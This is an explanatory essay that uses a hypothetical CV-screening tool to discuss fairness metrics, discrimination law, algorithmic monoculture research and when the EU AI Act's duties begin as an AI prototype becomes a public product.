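# Ethical Review and Fairness Testing When an AI Prototype Becomes a Public Product

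## What a prototype is, what public deployment is, and what is checked between them

A prototype is a working version of a system built to try an idea. Its users are its makers or a few people who know it is a trial. Public deployment means making the system available to people outside the group that built it, or using it on them, whether or not anyone pays. Two kinds of check can take place between these stages. In an ethical review, people other than the builders judge whether the system should be used, and on what conditions. Fairness testing measures whether the system's results or mistakes differ between groups of people.

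The people whom a system affects most are often not its users. A job applicant whose CV goes through a screening program never opens the program and may not know that it exists. In its questions and answers on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission gives the developer of a CV-screening tool as an example of a "provider" and a bank that uses the tool as an example of a "deployer". The Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release, so its duties begin roughly at release, though laws differ on what counts as release.

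The same person can hold both roles. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat anyone who builds a general-purpose model into their own application as a deployer. They add that a deployer who heavily modifies such a model may also take on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

### A hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, a programmer writes a tool that reads job applications and picks out the ones worth a recruiter's time. She tries it on applications from 80 people, 40 from group A and 40 from group B, which might be men and women or two ethnic groups. The tool shortlists 8 people from group A and 6 from group B. No one's chance of a job depends on the result, and she could reread all 80 applications herself if something looked odd. She is pleased with the tool and offers it to employers who together receive a million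 applications a year.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable result, which here is a place on the shortlist. For group A it is 8/40, or 20%, and for group B it is 6/40, or 15%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio for group B = 15% / 20% = 0.75

An applicant from group B was three-quarters as likely to be shortlisted as one from group A. If the rates hold after release and half of the million applications come from each group, the tool will shortlist 100,000 people from group A and 75,000 from group B. The ratio is still 0.75, but the difference grows from two people in the trial to 25,000 people a year.

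The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines both quantities this way for the bias audits that the city requires of automated hiring tools. For tools that score applicants, the rule instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the notice's worked example, a résumé screener selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. Among racial and ethnic groups, the lowest ratio is 0.84, for Black applicants. The auditor must also compare combinations of sex and race, where the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women, a gap that a comparison by sex alone would have missed.

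A single selection could change that ratio considerably, though. The screener selected 7 of 17 Native American women, and selecting an eighth would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The programmer's trial has the same weakness, since shortlisting one more person from group B would have raised the ratio from 0.75 to 0.875. The size of a sample therefore matters as much as the ratio calculated from it.

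### Four outcomes of a yes/no prediction

Selection rates show what share of each group was shortlisted, regardless of whether those people could do the job. To measure mistakes, the programmer has to know who could have done it. Suppose 10 people in each group could. Each of the 80 decisions then falls into one of four categories. "Positive" means only that the tool shortlisted the person, and "true" means that its decision was correct.

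| Outcome | What it means here | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | On the shortlist, and able to do the job | 6 | 3 |
| False positive | On the shortlist, but unable to do the job | 2 | 3 |
| False negative | Off the shortlist, but able to do the job | 4 | 7 |
| True negative | Off the shortlist, and unable to do the job | 28 | 27 |
| Total | | 40 | 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the tool shortlists. It is 2 of 30 in group A (about 7%) and 3 of 30 in group B (10%). The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the tool passes over. It is 4 of 10 in group A (40%) and 7 of 10 in group B (70%). On these figures, suitable applicants from group B fare much worse than the ratio of 0.75 suggests.

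The same shortlist could also have a less troubling explanation. If all six people the tool chose from group B were capable, it passed over 4 of the 10 capable people in each group, and the whole gap in selection rates came from two unsuitable people it chose from group A. The impact ratio is 0.75 in either case, so someone who knows only that ratio cannot tell which explanation is true.

Which kind of error causes harm depends on how the system is used. In hiring, a false negative hurts the applicant. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a trucking company that rejected women as drivers based on a test, although many of them had already done the work successfully. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, won relief for the women in 2021. Burrows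 formerly chaired the agency. Employers have trouble spotting false negatives in hiring because they seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

When police use face recognition to look for suspects, the danger is false positives. The European Commission warns that even a 0.1% error rate can matter a great deal in a large crowd. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, a 0.1% false positive rate would cast suspicion on about 100 innocent people daily.

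### Whether to use a system, and whether it treats groups alike

Reviewers and testers can reach opposite verdicts on one system. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) illustrates this crudely, through satire. It describes a company whose algorithm finds old people with few friends, so that drones can collect them and a factory can turn them into food. An audit shows that the algorithm picks 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but under 4% of every transgender or non-binary group. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all groups lie between 41% and 57%, and the auditors are satisfied. (The New York formula, applied to the chance of escape, would still give a ratio of 0.73 for the worst-off group, but more data could presumably close that gap too.) The narrators do not consider the objection that killing the elderly might be wrong in principle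 until the end, and they dismiss it as outside their job.

A system can treat every group equally and still be unacceptable to use. A program that reads employees' emotions from their faces could be equally accurate for every group, but the AI Act would still ban it from the workplace unless it served a medical or safety purpose, such as checking whether a pilot is tired. In their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach may apply this rule with perfect consistency, but shoe colour has nothing to do with running. Similarly, a hiring tool that sorted CVs by typeface might well achieve an impact ratio of 1.00, but any sensible reviewer would still reject it.

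A system can also pass ethical review but fail fairness testing. Few people would object to software that helps doctors recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. But Raman and colleagues report that such models are often more accurate on lighter skin because lighter-skinned patients are over-represented in their training images. Since the purpose is sound, the remedy is to repair the software or restrict its use.

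In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold that whether to use a system at all, which they call legitimacy, should be considered before questions about groups. In their view, arguing over how a fundamentally unjust institution distributes its decisions is at best a waste of time and at worst helps prop the institution up. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) explains this priority in terms of power, with legitimacy settling whether a system should have power over people and fairness concerning how that power should be exercised. Considering legitimacy first also has a tactical advantage. According to the textbook, critics often attack a system for bias because that argument is easier to make, but a firm can then even out its results and leave the original objection unanswered.

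Review also covers the conditions of use, where group statistics may again miss the problem. The textbook describes an automated system that decided who should have a state-funded carer. In the form's field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. An error like this could affect every group at the same rate, in which case an impact ratio would not reveal it. A reviewer might have required that applicants be able to add facts for which the form had no field.

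The two checks depend on each other. Reviewers need to know how large a gap is before they can set conditions, and testers need someone to decide which groups and which mistakes to measure. Even a good test result does not guarantee good results for people. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. Raman and colleagues account for this by distinguishing harms at the level of the model, the surrounding system and society. For the hiring tool, the model level is the shortlist. At the system level, recruiters may follow or overrule the shortlist, so a ratio of 0.75 could shrink or grow by the time anyone gets a job. The society level is the labour market as a whole, which a trial on 80 people cannot measure.

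### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law uses two terms that do not correspond exactly to review and testing. Disparate treatment means basing a decision about someone on a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. An employer would be doing this if it set the hiring tool to mark down everyone in group B.

A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intention behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be six feet tall. The rule excludes far more women than men, and even if workers must reach high shelves, step stools might be enough.

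A ratio of 0.75 does not by itself settle whether the hiring tool is unlawful. EEOC regulations generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, and group B's rate is below that threshold. But the applicants would also have to show that the tool caused the gap. The employer could reply that the tool's criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as a version of the tool that does the job about as well with a smaller gap.

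The programmer also cannot add points to every application from group B, because that would be disparate treatment. The Supreme Court sided with white employees whose employer had thrown out a promotion exam because of its racial impact. The Court held that an employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that the impact was unjustified.

This tension is now part of a political fight in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Burrows says this is wrong because the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects every race and both sexes equally. The department's opinion does not change the statute itself, or private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*,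 2026).

### From prototype to product in days

One person can now build large software very quickly with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports using agents to translate an existing 535,496-line programming tool into another language in 11 days, which he estimates would have taken a small team a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, the company that makes the agents, and the tool already had a large set of automatic tests that he could use to check the result. Other copies of the same AI reviewed the code.

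The programmer with the hiring tool starts with less. Nobody has handed her a set of tests for whether her tool treats people properly. And a team's year of work used to bring other people with it, such as a manager who had to approve the budget or a lawyer who read the contract, and any of them might have asked what the product would do to the people on the other end. She may meet none of them before she has something to sell. If those stages are missing, someone has to put the checks back deliberately, and the order matters:

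1. Decide whether the duty applies. The trial on 80 people may need little; the offer to employers is another matter.
2. Hold the ethical review. It comes before the main testing because there is no point in perfecting a system that nobody should use.
3. Test for unequal treatment, on more people than the first trial had, and measure mistakes as well as selection rates.
4. Run a pilot, meaning limited use on real cases with the results measured. Real applicants now bear the mistakes, so the pilot has to wait until the tool has passed its tests.
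5. Decide whether to release the tool, change it, restrict it or drop it.
6. Check again after release, because the applicants, the jobs and the tool itself will all change.

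## Why public release calls for a stricter standard than a personal project

All six steps take time and most cost money. Nobody would have told the programmer to convene a review panel before she sorted 80 applications to see whether her tool worked. The argument that she owes more once she sells the tool has two parts: that release raises the standard she has to meet, and that the checks should be compulsory, although a professional code or a good conscience might seem to be enough.

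Five changes at release justify a stricter standard. The risk passes to people who never agreed to it, and the same error rate harms more people. One system used everywhere can repeat its mistakes on the same people. The maker can see patterns in those mistakes that the people affected cannot. A widely used system is also hard to withdraw. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and for some products one or two do not apply.

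### Risk to people who did not accept it

If a program that someone writes to sort her own email fails, she loses her own messages, whereas a job applicant rejected by a screening program loses a chance at a job because of software that somebody else chose and that applicants can rarely avoid in practice. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

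Lack of consent alone does not justify a stricter standard, though. Employers have never asked applicants to agree to a tired interviewer, and drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them. Drivers do, however, have to pass a test given by someone else before they are allowed on the road. Shifting risk onto others supports this kind of independent check, but not a veto for everyone affected. The argument is also weaker when outsiders knowingly accept the risk, as volunteers do when they sign up for a trial version understanding what may go wrong.

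The problem is made worse because employers, not applicants, pay the programmer. When the tool shortlists weak candidates, recruiters waste time on interviews and complain. When it rejects strong candidates, the employer seldom finds out. Complaints will therefore push the programmer to reduce false positives, while false negatives, which hurt applicants most, can go uncorrected for years.

### More people harmed, and a cheaper check

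At a million applications a year, the trial's gap of two people grows to 25,000. If the error rates from the trial also hold, the tool rejects 50,000 suitable people in group A and 87,500 in group B.

But the benefits grow at the same pace. Screening a million applications fills 175,000 places on shortlists and saves recruiters a lot of reading. A rejection is no worse for the applicant when more people are rejected, so it is not obvious why a ratio of 0.75 should be tolerable in a trial but not in a product.

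The trial could be held to a looser standard partly because nothing depended on it. A proper fairness test would also have been expensive for so few people. If the test costs $20,000, that is $250 for each of the 80 people in the trial, which is absurd for an experiment that decides nothing. With a million applicants, the same test costs two cents per person, so expense is no longer an excuse for skipping it.

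### The same mistake, repeated on the same people

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) conclude that a manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces does not, in general, wrong the people she turns away.

Creel and Hellman reach this conclusion by asking what the complaint of arbitrariness could mean. An algorithm follows rules, so the complaint is most plausibly that its rule serves the employer's own aims badly. An applicant who objects on that ground is claiming that the employer has a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and they find no basis for such a duty. They allow exceptions. An employer that advertises its criteria and then ignores them may have broken a promise, and criminal courts owe people accuracy. Rejecting someone because of her race also wrongs her, but it would do so even if it helped the employer.

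A foolish rule does more harm when many employers apply it. Software picks up such rules from accidents in its training data. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to recognise pneumonia but had learned to spot the word PORTABLE, which the scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. They then imagine a hiring tool that learns to reject graduates of Williams College because its training data happened to include a few who were terrible employees. A graduate rejected by one employer could still find work elsewhere in the sector, unless every other employer used the same tool.

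Exclusion from a whole field of opportunity is a serious harm on many moral theories, whether they put freedom, human capabilities or equal standing first, so it needs a justification. A rule that does not even serve the employers who use it has none. Serving their interests provides some justification, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough when the exclusion is nearly complete. The wrong is more serious when the tool covers more of the sector and when people have a greater need for what they are shut out of.

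This wrong can occur even in a system that passes every comparison between groups, because the people it misclassifies may have nothing else in common. Creel and Hellman propose spreading the mistakes across different people. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another identifies all of them except Alice. If a vendor uses only one of these models, Juan or Alice is shut out at every employer it serves. If it instead picks a model at random for each decision, both have a chance with some employers, with no loss of accuracy.

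Products from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on models that perform equally well but behave differently. It warns that developers who adopt popular models and settings out of convenience end up with systems that behave alike. The programmer's product could therefore fail in the same cases as her rivals' products, even if it shares none of their code.

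#### Measuring repeated rejection

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this worry into a number. They take the share of people whom every decision-maker fails, and divide it by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

ratio = share failed by everyone / (failure rate of first × failure rate of second × ...)

A ratio of 1 means that the same people are rejected everywhere no more often than they would be by chance. Suppose three employers each use a tool that rejects 40% of suitable applicants, the rate for group A in the trial. If the tools err independently, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of suitable applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers share one tool, 40% are rejected by all three, and the ratio is 0.40 / 0.064 = 6.25. Each employer's own error rate is 40% either way, so none of them would notice the difference in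 its own records.

The team then tested whether shared training data raises the ratio. They trained sets of models on German credit records and US census data, giving the models either the same records or separate samples from the same source. The error rates hardly differed, but the models with the same records usually failed the same people more often. In the census data, these repeated failures showed up for individuals, while the ratio for racial groups stayed near 1, so a test that compared only racial groups would have missed them.

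They had also predicted that models built on one shared general-purpose model would repeat their failures more, but the results were mixed. In the image experiments, models trained from scratch repeated their failures more than models built on a shared base. The text results fit the prediction better.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) applies the same idea to products on the market. It covers three commercial systems each for images, speech and text, across eleven datasets. In every setting, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap is probably harmless, since any speech recogniser will fail on a mumbled recording.

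In the 2026 study mentioned above, Bommasani and colleagues examined real hiring records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The data cover about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants had to send 25 applications to bring the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The vendor also kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications to several employers.

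Most people in the data applied only once, so the 4% figure covers only a small minority. The study did not measure who could do the jobs, and some of those people may have been unsuitable for all ten. The researchers also looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, where repeated rejections matched chance almost exactly. They take this as a sign that algorithms produce something new. But experiments of that kind use invented applicants with similar CVs, who give employers less to agree about than real people do.

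#### Whether repetition leaves more people without work

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about shared hiring algorithms excluding people from work is largely mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, and sharing changes only which ten. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up becomes the next firm's top choice. In their example with three candidates and two firms, if the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless, whether the firms share one algorithm or use two.

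If the number of jobs stays the same, a hiring tool shared by many employers does not by itself create unemployment, because a job denied to one applicant goes to another. This reasoning does not apply to goods that are not scarce, such as a correct diagnosis. If every clinic uses the same melanoma software and it misreads dark skin, no other patient gains the diagnosis that a dark-skinned patient missed. Even in hiring, it matters whether the same person is rejected every time, because a year without work for one person is worse than two months without work for each of six.

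Hedden and Raghavan accept a different objection to relying on a single algorithm. Several algorithms of similar quality will together use more information than one alone, and they are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance. A single tool that combined them could recover this advantage, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

Repeated rejection is a minor concern for the programmer while she has a few small clients, but it becomes serious if she supplies much of an industry or if her competitors trained their tools on the same data.

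### What the maker can see, and what she can undo

The programmer can look through a million decisions in her logs, but a rejected applicant sees only their own. Hedden and Raghavan describe how one employer after another turned down Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which seemed to mark him down because of a mental health condition. Most people in his position would have no way of finding this out.

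The maker also lacks some information. Only about 40% of the applicants in the pymetrics data stated their race, and each employer decided whether the vendor could ask. The programmer will see a difference between groups only if she collects the data that reveals it, which is much easier to arrange before release than afterwards. Hedden and Raghavan point out, in favour of widely shared tools, that discrimination may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many, but this helps only people with access to that algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues needed an agreement with the vendor for their study, which they describe as the first to observe such decisions across several employers.

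The difficulty of withdrawing a public product is the weakest of the five reasons. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, mention the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which reorganised its work around an AI moderator and then had to return to human moderators, although the software was technically working properly. Yle managed the change. A company that runs software on its own servers can correct a fault for every customer overnight, but it cannot reopen last year's vacancies. Switching the tool off is also harder once customers have downloaded it or let go of the recruiters who used to read the applications.

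### Why advice may not be enough

A conscientious programmer might decide to test her tool after reading all this. Whether anyone should require her to is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from interviews with people who build such systems.

Vakkuri and colleagues published their study in 2020, before the EU had its AI Act. They spoke to eight people on three Finnish healthcare projects: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-based aid to diagnosis, and an indoor navigation system. They chose healthcare because they expected more attention to ethics there than elsewhere. All three teams were building prototypes, but customers were already trying them out. None of the teams had discussed how their system might affect people.

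A developer on the navigation project said, "It is just a prototype." An analyst working on the marginalisation tool gave the same reason for thinking that it raised no issues of responsibility. The analyst could imagine the tool leading a school to take pointless action, but did not think anyone would die as a result. Yet when the interviewers asked about possible harms, the developers named several and took them seriously. They seem not to have thought about these harms until an outsider asked, which is a modest argument for outside review.

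Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. They left the word "fairness" out of their invitations to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. Eleven of the 26 used no technique to promote fairness.

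Only three of the 26 used metrics designed to measure fairness. Eleven relied on general performance measures, and one interviewee considered a model fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The trial of the hiring tool shows the problem with judging fairness by accuracy. The tool was right about 64 of the 80 applicants, exactly 80%, but it passed over seven of the ten suitable people in group B.

Two remarks in these interviews are relevant to whether the checks should be compulsory. A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness would become a lower priority unless someone framed it as a product requirement. A software developer said his project had involved no trade-off with fairness because nobody had required any.

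de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, talked to 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. They worked on four projects, including a sign-language translator and a face recognition system. These teams did make an effort. Some of them tried their software on people with different skin tones, and others generated artificial examples of people who were missing from the data. But they improvised their methods, and professional testers had little part in the work. Several said that time pressure had kept them from testing fully or looking into bias in any depth.

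These samples are too small to show how common such habits are. The 26 practitioners came through personal contacts and an open call on LinkedIn, and the 22 all worked for one company. Even with a random sample of 26, the true share who leave fairness out could be anywhere between about 43% and 78%. Participants may also have described their own work more favorably than a colleague would. The studies did not check whether untested products harmed anyone, or compare teams that had to test with teams that did not have to. The interviews make it plausible that a requirement would change what developers do, but they do not measure by how much.

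The remaining argument for making fairness tests compulsory is about incentives. A firm that delays its product for a fairness test falls behind a rival that skips the test, and the people who benefit from the test are not customers of either firm. Professional codes do little to counter this incentive. Vakkuri and colleagues cite research finding that the ethical guidelines of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had very little effect on how developers worked.

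The data science manager's "product requirement" could come from a client's contract rather than a legislature. But an employer that never sees the good candidates it has lost has little reason to write one in unless it fears a lawsuit. Some outside pressure is therefore necessary, and the cost of complying has to be weighed against the harm it prevents.

### Objections to a compulsory check

#### A small private tool can do grave harm

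A program can seriously affect other people even if only its maker uses it. A landlord might write one to choose among five applicants for a flat, and one of them could end up without a home because of a rule he made up one evening. If the duty to review a program depended on its number of users, it would not apply to him but would apply to the maker of a popular recipe app.

The case shows that stakes matter as well as reach. Creel and Hellman likewise single out two factors, the extent of the exclusion and the importance of what people lose. The landlord imposes a risk on people who did not accept it and cannot see his rule. Using the program on outsiders already counts as public deployment. But a statistical test would be useless to him, since with five applicants a single decision would greatly change the result. He needs another person to read the rule and say whether it is a decent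 way to choose a tenant.

#### The human process may be worse

People rejected others unfairly long before they used software to do it. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al.) cites research that traced 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions to 21% of firms. Someone who applies to one of those firms might do much better if a program made the decision.

Suppose the recruiters whom the hiring tool replaces would shortlist 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The tool, which shortlists 15% of group B, would then give that group 25,000 extra places a year, and each month of delay would deprive it of about 2,100. A slow review would do real damage. But if the recruiters would have shortlisted 18% of group B, the group would lose 15,000 places a year under the tool. Nobody can tell which case is true without measuring, so the objection is a reason to keep reviews short and to compare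 a tool with whatever it replaces, but a poor reason to skip review.

#### A review can give false reassurance

The pymetrics records give reason to doubt that any test is better than none. The company's researchers had published an analysis of selection rates across all applications, and it showed no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues found much the same when they pooled the applications. They then looked at each position separately, because US guidelines define adverse impact by position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group fell below the 80% threshold and chance was an unlikely explanation.

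| Group | Selection rate, all applications | Impact ratio, all applications | Share of positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The last column includes only positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race, and it accounts for the gaps that would appear by chance across hundreds of tests. Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Averaging over every job had hidden this. The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

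An employer that saw only the pooled figures would have been misled, even though the figures were accurate. A legal requirement that accepted such a report could make matters worse, because the employer would stop looking further. Anyone who requires fairness testing must therefore specify what the test compares and at what level.

### The case for free experimentation

Some critics think developers shouldn't need anyone's approval to release a product. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that the law should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default, and that anyone who wants to stop one should have to show that it will cause serious harm. He reasons that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology, and that a policy designed around the worst cases will also prevent the best ones. In his view, people adapt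 to new tools, makers learn from failures that no committee would have predicted, and courts and consumer protection agencies can deal with harm when it appears. His main example is the commercial internet, which American companies built in the 1990s largely without asking for approval.

The losses from caution are also hard to see. If the programmer gives up because a review would take six months, the people her tool would have shortlisted never learn that it might have existed. The economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about medicines in 1973. After Congress began in 1962 to require proof that new drugs worked, fewer reached the American market, and he calculated that patients lost more than they gained. His estimate doesn't transfer directly to software, because a drug trial can take years, whereas the calculations in a New York bias audit are mostly division once someone has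 the data. But a review that became as slow and expensive as a drug trial would be open to the same objection.

This case is convincing for the prototype. The trial on 80 applications was not used to make decisions about anyone, and a formal review would have taken more resources than the trial itself. However, Vakkuri and colleagues point out that prototypes shape the products that follow, and that early design choices can be difficult to undo. That is a good reason for the programmer to think about fairness from the beginning, but it doesn't mean she should need permission to begin.

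After release, the case for a stricter standard depends on whether the people harmed can notice the harm and act on it. A cook who dislikes a recipe app deletes it, and the maker soon hears about it. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool does not know what the tool did to her, cannot compare her result with anyone else's, and cannot choose a different tool. Learning from failure works badly when the maker never hears about the failures. Thierer accepts restricting a technology in advance when it threatens immediate and irreversible harm, or a catastrophe. A missed interview does not meet that threshold, so he would presumably leave hiring tools to the courts, although an applicant can sue only if she suspects that something went wrong.

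### The version that survives

These objections show that not every product needs a full review before release. But anyone who uses a system to make important decisions about outsiders, or supplies it for that purpose, still has a duty to check it if those outsiders cannot see the pattern in its decisions. How much checking is needed depends on what those people stand to lose and how many of them there are. The landlord with five applicants needs a second reader, while the programmer with a million needs an ethical review and a test that compares her tool with the recruiters it replaces, separately for each kind of job.

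The argument for requiring firms to test their products is weaker than the argument that they have a duty to do so. It relies on interviews with a few dozen developers and on the fact that testing protects people other than those who pay for it. It would weaken further if firms turned out to test just as well voluntarily. Experiments that aren't used to make decisions about people would remain exempt.

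## Deciding when a project has become a public product

A programmer owes people outside the project an ethical and fairness review once her tool helps make important decisions about them. This seldom happens exactly at launch. A tool can reach strangers months before anyone pays for it, through a favour to a friend, a free trial or a link to its code, so she needs a way to notice when it starts being used for such decisions.

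### Five questions

1. Whom does the system affect? Include the people it makes judgements about as well as the people who operate it. If the list contains nobody outside the group that built the system, the duty has not begun.
2. Did those people agree? They must know that the system is on trial and be able to refuse without losing out. An employer cannot agree on behalf of its applicants.
3. How serious is the decision? A bad recipe spoils a dinner, while a wrong rejection can cost someone a job.
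4. How many people does it reach?
5. Can anyone undo a mistake, and would anyone notice it in time?

Questions 1 to 3 determine whether the duty has begun, and questions 4 and 5 help determine how much checking is enough. Consent weakens the duty but does not always remove it. For example, ethics boards review medical trials even though every patient has signed a consent form.

The hiring tool gives different answers at four moments in its life.

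| | Maker's own trial | Friend's firm | Free public beta | Paid sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it affect? | Nobody, since no one acts on the shortlist | Applicants to one firm | Applicants to any firm that signs up | Applicants to every customer |
| Did they agree? | No decision to agree to | No, only the friend did | No, only the employers did | No |
| How serious is it? | Nothing at stake | A chance of a job | A chance of a job | A chance of a job |
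| How many people? | 80 | 160 | Unknown | A million applications a year |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by deleting the output | Yes, until the firm fills the job | Seldom | Seldom |

By these answers, the duty begins at the friend's firm, well before the tool has a price. Suppose the 160 applicants are split evenly between the two groups and the tool's error rates are the same as in the trial. Forty of the applicants could do the job, and the tool would reject 22 of them. An impact ratio would be unreliable with so few people, but the firm can check the tool without one. Someone there can read all 160 applications in a working day, at three minutes each, and compare their choices with the tool's shortlist.

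Once the beta opens, the programmer no longer knows who is applying, or for what. The ethical review and the larger fairness test therefore have to come before the beta, rather than between the beta and the sale. Someone else should also ask her the five questions, because the Finnish healthcare developers in the 2020 interviews could readily name possible harms, but only after an outsider had asked.

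### Where the EU AI Act draws the line

The EU AI Act ties most of its duties to two events. "Placing on the market" means making a system available on the EU market for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or for the supplier's own use. Under the definitions that accompany the Act's *Article 2*, which the EU amended in 2026, a provider is anyone who develops a system and does either under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge".

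Giving the friend's firm a free copy therefore makes the programmer a provider and the firm a deployer. Filtering job applications is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. In this case, the law and the five questions give the same date.

The trial on 80 applications falls outside the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before either event. Other EU law still applies at that stage, including data protection law, which limits what she can do with the applicants' CVs. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The European Commission explains that such tests of high-risk systems need an approved plan, informed consent and results that the tester can reverse or disregard.

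Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, note that the Act defines real-world testing but not "real-world conditions". They consider it clear that a system cannot influence decisions about individuals while it is still in the exempt phase. Their hard case is a device in a hospital room that sends conversations and diagnoses to a laboratory without showing the doctors anything. They think this may well count as real-world testing, because the developer is testing the system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A device that only checked whether the data transfer worked might remain exempt.

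The programmer could similarly let her tool score applicants at the friend's firm while the recruiters decide without seeing the scores. No applicant would gain or lose anything, so she would not yet need a review under the five questions, but the Act might already apply. Meszaros and colleagues are cautious about such arrangements because a developer could split a diagnostic platform into three systems, get approval to test one of them in a hospital, and quietly use the data to test the other two in the laboratory.

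#### Hobbyists and free software

People who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, such as sorting their own email with a program they wrote, have no deployer's duties under the Act. But the exemption does not cover a provider's duties, so someone who writes software as a hobby and then supplies it to others may still have those.

A separate exemption covers systems released under free and open-source licences, which let anyone copy and change the code. It does not apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, so the programmer could not avoid the rules by releasing her hiring tool under such a licence.

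A hobbyist who posts code online is harder to classify. Making a system available on the market requires "a commercial activity", whether or not the system is free. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that EU product guidance interprets this as a business-related context. Under that guidance, whether a non-profit's activity is commercial depends on how regularly it supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the organisation's intentions. A person who posts a program once may therefore not have placed anything on the market. An employer who downloads the program and uses it to screen applicants is still a deployer.

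### Tools that stay inside an organisation

If an employer builds the hiring tool itself and never shares it, the applicants are still outsiders and can lose just as much. The AI Act appears to cover this case, since its term "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's "own use".

People disagree about how far the Act covers a developer's internal use of its own AI. The question matters most for AI companies, which often use their best models in-house before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the Act generally applies to internal use, although he calls the matter an open question.

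Three provisions seem to conflict with Pistillo's reading of the Act. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, which suggests that a company may use one internally without triggering any obligations. Pistillo replies that a model counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The second provision excludes development before release, but he argues that this exclusion ends when any use begins, inside or outside the company. The third exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and he considers this exemption narrow.

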